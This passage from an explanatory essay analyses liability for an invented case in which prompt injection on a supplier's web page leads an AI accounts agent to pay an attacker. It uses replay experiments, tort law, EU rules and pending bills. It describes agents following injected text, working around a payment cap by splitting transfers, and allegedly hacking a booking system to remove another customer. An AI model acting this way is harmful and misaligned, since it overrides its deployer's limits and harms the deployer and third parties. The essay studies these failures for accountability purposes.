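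|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | – |
| Clean page | 6% | 93% |
| Correct payee check | 30% | 63% |
| Payment cap below the invoice sum | 0% | 100% |

Each of the three probabilities describes what would have happened after one change. They add up to 256%, so they can't be shares of the loss. The cap has the highest figure, but it is the crudest change because it would have blocked a legitimate payment of the same invoice.

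Replays therefore help to identify which parties to consider. A party whose conduct made no difference, alone or in combination with others, can usually drop out of the dispute. The liability of the others depends on whether they had a duty to prevent this kind of loss, took reasonable care, and could have foreseen the attack, and on the terms of their contracts.

### Matching edits to parties

Each party controls a different part of the run, so each needs its own edit. The first two counts in the table come from the earlier replays, and the other three are newly invented.

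| Party | Edit | Payments to the attacker | What the edit cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Remove the attacker's text from the page | 3 of 50 | Who wrote the text, or whether the supplier should have kept them out |
| Tool provider | Return the response the specification required | 15 of 50 | Why the service responded wrongly |
| Deployer | Allow payments only to the account on the invoice | 0 of 50 | Whether a careful company would have set this limit |
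| Deployer | Tell the agent in the system prompt to stop if bank details disagree | 6 of 50 | Whether a careful company would have thought of this instruction |
| Model developer | Run a different model on the same context | 9 of 50 | Whether the developer could have made the original model safer |

Removing the attacker's text shows how much it mattered, but can't separate the attacker's responsibility from that of the supplier, whose weak security may have let the attacker in, because the agent reads the same page whether or not the supplier was careless. US courts have faced this problem in cases that didn't involve AI. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford*, a hacker got into a car dealer's email and sent a buyer false bank details, and the buyer paid the hacker about $736,000 for 20 cars. In 2018 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a trial on whether either business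 had been careless and how to divide the loss between them.

Correcting the payee check's response shows how the error affected the agent, but not what caused the error. A bug, an out-of-date database or a bribed employee could each have produced the word "verified". To find the cause, the investigator needs the provider's test results, change history and earlier complaints. A court can sometimes infer fault without these records. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light. A payee check that verifies an account belonging to somebody else might support a similar inference.

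The specification may also be at fault. If it required the service to check only that an account number had a valid format, then "verified" was the correct response and this edit would change nothing. The company could still argue that the provider had misled it about what the service did.

For the deployer, the investigator changes the stand-in payment tool or the system prompt and leaves the altered page and the wrong response in place. The replay has to continue past any refusal, because the agent may look for a way around it. If the company had capped only single transfers, the agent might have split the invoice into two smaller payments. A rule that the agent may pay only the account on the invoice is a fairer test than a cap, since it leaves the agent free to pay the supplier. But it would also block payments to suppliers who had really changed banks. The investigator can estimate how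 often that would happen by replaying ordinary invoices under the same rule.

Running a different model may test the company's choice of model as well as the developer's work. In Zscaler's test, 22 of 26 models read a malicious page and didn't pay. A result like that could count against the developer of a model that paid, and also against a company that could have picked another model. The comparison is fair only if the other model was available when the company made its choice and can do the same work, including making legitimate payments, since a model that never pays anyone would also pass the test.

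In US product liability law, someone who claims that a design was defective usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Another firm's model that resists injections better is indirect evidence of this, because it also differs in many other ways. A closer test, which usually only the developer can run, would compare the same model with and without a particular safeguard.

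### What happens when the investigator edits only tool outputs

If an investigator changes only the page and the payee check, the company's permissions, its system prompt and the model stay the same in every replay, so the results can't show that these three had any effect.

The earlier Shapley shares, 0.52 for the page and 0.28 for the payee check, divided the whole effect between inputs that belong to outsiders. If the investigator adds the missing payment cap as a third factor, the shares change, as they did with the employee's request. The missing cap gets the largest share, 0.34, while the page's share falls to 0.30 and the check's to 0.18, even though the agent and the loss are the same.

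The company normally holds the logs and pays for the first investigation, so it has the means and a motive to test only inputs that came from outside. A tool provider would have the opposite motive. If the parties agree on a test plan beforehand, it should include edits proposed by each of them.

Some harms involve no malicious input. Axios describes an Australian user who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer from the class. If nothing the agent read had told it to do this, an investigator who only swapped tool outputs might find no cause. Changing the user's request, the agent's permissions and the model would be more useful.

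### Why an approval step can't simply be replayed

To test whether human approval would have saved the money, the investigator has to know what the human would have done.

Suppose a clerk would have approved a fraction q of the bad payments that the agent proposed. If a rejection ends the matter, then

rate of payment to the attacker = 0.82 × q

and the probability that the missing approval step was necessary for the loss is 1 − q. A careful clerk with q = 0.1 would reduce the rate to about 8%. A clerk who approves nearly everything, with q = 0.9, would leave it at 74%. The replays supply the 0.82, but the conclusion depends on q, which they don't measure.

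The clerk's decision would depend on how many requests arrived that day, whether the screen showed the invoice next to the new account number, and what the payee check had reported. In the harmful run, the clerk would have seen the same false "verified" as the agent, so the approval step wouldn't have been an independent safeguard. Correcting the payee check would probably have helped the clerk spot the fraud too.

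An investigator could have a language model play the clerk, but this would measure the model's behavior rather than a clerk's. Records of how often the company's staff had rejected similar payments would be better evidence. The company could also mix false payments into a clerk's ordinary work and count how many the clerk approves, although staff would probably be more alert after a large loss than before it.

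Little is known about how well such approvals work in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, asked the head of a company that sells agent controls to banks what had triggered a human approval or a stop in a live deployment. He said the company doesn't discuss individual customers' operations. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, warned at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible.

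Even if approval would have prevented the loss, the company may not have been negligent in not requiring it. Under a rough test that US judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a barge, a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Whether requiring approval is worth the cost depends on how common such attacks are, which replaying one incident can't show. Suppose a malicious page reaches the agent once in 10,000 payments and a successful attack costs $100,000. At a success rate of 82%, the expected loss is $8.20 per payment. If each approval takes a clerk five minutes and costs $3.33, it is worthwhile if the clerk catches at least 41% of the bad payments. If malicious pages appear only once in 100,000 payments, the expected loss is 82 cents, and approval costs more than that even if the clerk catches every bad payment.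 The company might then require approval only for changed bank details.

### When a criminal comes between

The company, the tool provider and the developer could all argue that only the attacker, who committed a crime, should pay. Courts often used to accept that an outsider's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between someone's carelessness and the harm.

The modern US rule is narrower. Under the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute summarizes and tries to improve US case law, a crime doesn't excuse a careless party if the danger of such a crime is part of what made the conduct careless. A locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't avoid liability just because the burglar broke the law.

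The payee-check firm is much like the locksmith, because customers use its service to catch payments to the wrong account. The company and the developer may have a better argument, since neither sells protection against fraud. But prompt injection was a well-known risk by 2026, so a company that lets an agent read the open web and send money would find it hard to call an injection unforeseeable. The executive Constantin interviewed said "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". He has products to sell, but Google's engineers don't expect a permanent solution either.

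It probably wouldn't help the company much to argue that it didn't foresee an altered page and a broken payee check on the same day. Courts generally ask whether a party could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events.

The replay rate roughly indicates how easily a party could have found the weakness beforehand. If an attack works 82% of the time, two tests have a 97% chance of revealing it. If it works 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance. But the tester first has to think of the attack, and a replay can't show whether a reasonable tester would have done so.

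### Comparative fault

Most US states divide a loss by comparative fault. The jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and the claimant's own percentage reduces what it can recover. The company is both the deployer and the victim, so any fault assigned to it for loose permissions reduces its recovery. In many states it would recover nothing if its share were more than half, and in some a share of exactly half would also bar recovery.

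The Restatement's volume on dividing liability lists two factors for setting the percentages: the nature of each party's risky conduct, including what the party knew and intended, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. Replay results are relevant to the causal connection but not to knowledge or intent, so a jury could give the attacker most of the blame even if the missing payment cap had a higher probability of necessity.

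Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the jury gives 60% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the company, 15% to the payee-check firm and 5% to the model developer. The attacker has disappeared. If each party pays only its own share, the company recovers $20,000 and bears the remaining $80,000, which is its own share plus the attacker's.

Under the Restatement, someone who is liable for failing to protect a person from the specific risk of an intentional wrong has to pay the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. If a court applied this rule to the payee-check firm, the firm would owe $75,000 and the company would be left with only $20,000 of the loss. The attacker would also be liable for the other defendants' shares, but this helps only if somebody finds the attacker.

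Some courts have refused to let juries compare negligence with intentional wrongdoing. In a 1997 case, an unknown attacker had shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park. The Florida Supreme Court didn't let the businesses responsible for the car park reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman, whose crime they should have guarded against.

State law varies widely on these points. The Restatement's rules on shares were written for physical injury and damage to physical property, so a court would have to extend them to cover a lost payment.

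### An honest fault in the API

Now suppose there was no attacker. The payee-check firm also supplies account numbers, and a bug makes its API return the account of another business with a similar name. The agent pays that business. If the investigator substitutes the correct response, wrong payments might fall from 41 of 50 to 3 of 50, the same drop as in the altered-page case.

The replays look the same, but there is no wrongdoer to take 60% of the fault. If the other parties share the blame in the same proportions as before, the company now bears 50%, the payee-check firm 37.5% and the developer 12.5%.

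| | Attack, each party pays its own share | Attack, payee-check firm also pays the attacker's share | Honest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's share of the fault | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Payee-check firm pays | $15,000 | $75,000 | $37,500 |
| Model developer pays | $5,000 | $5,000 | $12,500 |
| Company is left with | $80,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

The company's share of the fault has risen from 20% to 50%, although it behaved no differently. It still recovers more than in the first column, where it had to bear the share of an attacker nobody could find. But in a state that bars claims by a plaintiff who is exactly 50% at fault, it would recover nothing.

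If the fault was honest, the company can also find whoever received the money. A business that receives money by mistake generally has to return it, so the parties may have only costs and delays to argue about. If the money is gone, the payee-check firm can't blame a criminal, and the dispute depends on whether the firm took reasonable care and what its contract promised. A firm that took reasonable care can still have bugs. If it also promised nothing about accuracy, the company might have no claim against it, even if the replays clearly showed that the wrong response caused the payment.

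### Third-party acts in EU product liability

The EU's 2024 product liability directive could cover the earlier example of the consumer whose agent destroys the family's photographs, but it doesn't cover the company's payment.

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's act also contributed to the damage. The directive's introductory text gives the example of an outsider who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. If the agent was defective, its manufacturer owes the family full compensation and can then try to recover money from the attacker under national law. The manufacturer therefore bears the risk that nobody catches the attacker, a risk that falls on the victim in some US states.

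The rule applies only to defective products, and one successful attack doesn't prove a defect. The court has to ask whether the agent, including its cybersecurity, was as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

The injured person's own carelessness can reduce their compensation. The directive's example is failing to install an update that would have prevented the damage. An investigator could install the update and replay the attack to see whether the damage still occurs.

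The 1985 directive had the same rule on third parties, and that directive still applies to products placed on the market or put into service before 9 December 2026. The new directive applies mainly to manufacturers. A business that only uses an agent isn't liable under it, but one that sells an agent under its own name is, and the maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be too.

### Contracts that move the loss

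Contracts matter more for a lost payment than for an injury, because US courts often don't let one party to a contract sue the other in negligence for a purely financial loss. If the payee-check firm's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, and the company pays $2,000 a year, the company may recover at most $2,000 from the firm, even with better replay evidence.

Large providers have been moving more of the risk to their customers. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes terms that, from 30 October 2026, make business customers entirely responsible for AI errors. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products, and it can opt out only of the arbitration clause. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes a major provider's terms, which make the customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake.

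Such a term binds the customer that accepted it, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, summarized in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), points out that contracts between vendors and businesses don't bind consumers or regulators. Courts may also look closely at a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent in practice. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

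Contracts can also set standards of conduct. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to businesses that build on its models and includes guidelines for agentic use. If a company ignored the model developer's guidelines, the developer could use that as evidence that the company had been careless. An investigator could then replay the run with the company following the guidelines to see whether the outcome would have been different.

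### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its main provisions. The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to those who run agents and those who develop them:

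- An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and didn't build in reasonable safeguards against it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop violations.

In that description, the agent acts recklessly, and it isn't obvious how a court would judge whether software was reckless. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes a newspaper article in which Hawley instead wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Under that reading, the permissions and instructions the company gave the agent would be central.

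The bill covers hacking, so it probably wouldn't apply to the invented payment. The attacker broke into a website, but the accounts agent only made a transfer with a tool it had permission to use. The bill would be more relevant if the altered page had led the agent to break into the supplier's systems. The company could then use a clean-page replay as evidence that the agent wouldn't have broken in without the alteration. To test the developer's part, an investigator could keep the altered page, add the missing safeguard and count the break-ins again. This wouldn't show whether a reasonable developer would have included the safeguard.

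The bill is not law. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says that the senators "announced" the legislation, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it as introduced. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) listed it among proposals for the Congress that begins in January 2027, along with the CLAIM Act, a House bill on the same subject. Bills that haven't passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the senators would have to introduce theirs again. The Democrats will control the new Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has opposed anything that could hinder the AI industry.

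The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, is less specific to hacking. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would apply product liability law to AI systems. Private parties and attorneys general could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty.

### The case for deployers

In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is bound when a human employee signs a contract in its name, and Schneier sees no reason to excuse it when software does the same job. If companies could avoid liability by blaming faulty AI, they would have a reason beyond lower cost to replace people with it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

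US law reaches a similar result for a different reason. Dickinson Wright explains that the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so a company can't claim that the program acted on its own. In California, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault, so they could use an edited replay to show that a tool provider's error contributed to the harm.

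A further, practical argument is that the deployer decides what the agent may do and knows how much money is at stake. In the invented case, the company could have prevented the loss with a simple rule about accounts, without understanding how the model worked.

However, a deployer controls the permissions but not the model. It can't retrain the model or find out why it acted on the page, and it may have to accept the provider's terms to use the product. Strict permissions also make an agent much less useful, and Painter's warning about speed applies to any deployer that relies on human approval.

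Schneier's argument works best when the agent harms an outsider, who shouldn't have to work out which of several firms was at fault. It helps less in the invented payment case, where the deployer is the victim and already bears the loss, so the dispute is about how much of that loss it can pass on.

### The case for developers

Hawley argues that agents are products and that their makers should pay when reckless design causes serious harm. He expects liability to make developers more careful in training. Lior told Axios that leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though she would also assign a share to firms that host or deploy models if their choices contributed to the harm. A developer who makes a model more resistant to injection protects every company that uses it, while a deployer can protect only itself.

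RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) replies that the person who commits a crime should be liable for it. It compares Hawley's proposal to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison fits a criminal who deliberately uses an agent to hack, but it fits prompt injection poorly, because there the attacker turns the product against its own user. A better comparison would be a car that strangers could steer from the roadside, and the manufacturer of such a car would have trouble placing all the blame on the strangers.

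A better objection is that model developers don't know what permissions each customer will give an agent. If developers had to pay for every successful injection, customers would have less reason to limit those permissions, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones. Nobody knows how to make a model completely resistant to injection, so full liability would partly be insurance.

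These objections apply mainly to strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. A claimant would instead have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is hard while the industry has not settled what reasonable care means. Calo thinks negligence law can still push firms towards better safeguards, as it has in computer security. Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for strict developer liability, but the bill Hawley announced the next day would require reasonable safeguards, which is closer to Calo's position.

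### The case for tool providers

The payee-check firm sold a service meant to catch this kind of payment. It may have been the only party that could see who owned the account, and one correction to its database would have protected all its customers. The company had paid for the check so that it wouldn't have to investigate each account itself. If the firm doesn't have to pay when its answer is wrong, it has less reason to keep its data accurate.

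The provider can reply that it doesn't know how customers use its answers. It charges the same few cents to check a $50 payment as a $5 million one, and it may have expected a person to compare the answer with the invoice. Full liability could lead it to raise its prices, return "unable to check" whenever it had any doubt, or refuse to serve agents. The company could have treated "verified" as one piece of evidence and still stopped the payment because the invoice listed a different account.

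The strength of this reply depends on what the provider promised. A firm that advertises protection for automated payments can't easily claim that it expected a human to check the result. A free weather service has a much better case if an agent uses its forecast to schedule a crane and the forecast is wrong. The payee-check firm's argument is also weaker than a general website's, because its customers have little use for an answer they can't rely on.

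### Paying without finding fault

Lawmakers could also make the division of blame less important. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. One gives firms immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. The other is a no-fault scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was to blame.

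Under a no-fault scheme, the company might only have to show that its agent had sent the money to the wrong account, which the log already records. The scheme would still need rules about who pays into it. If tool providers, deployers and developers all paid the same amount regardless of their record, none of them would have a financial reason to prevent future losses. The scheme's managers could use edited replays to see which safeguards would have prevented the most losses, and charge less to firms that adopt them.
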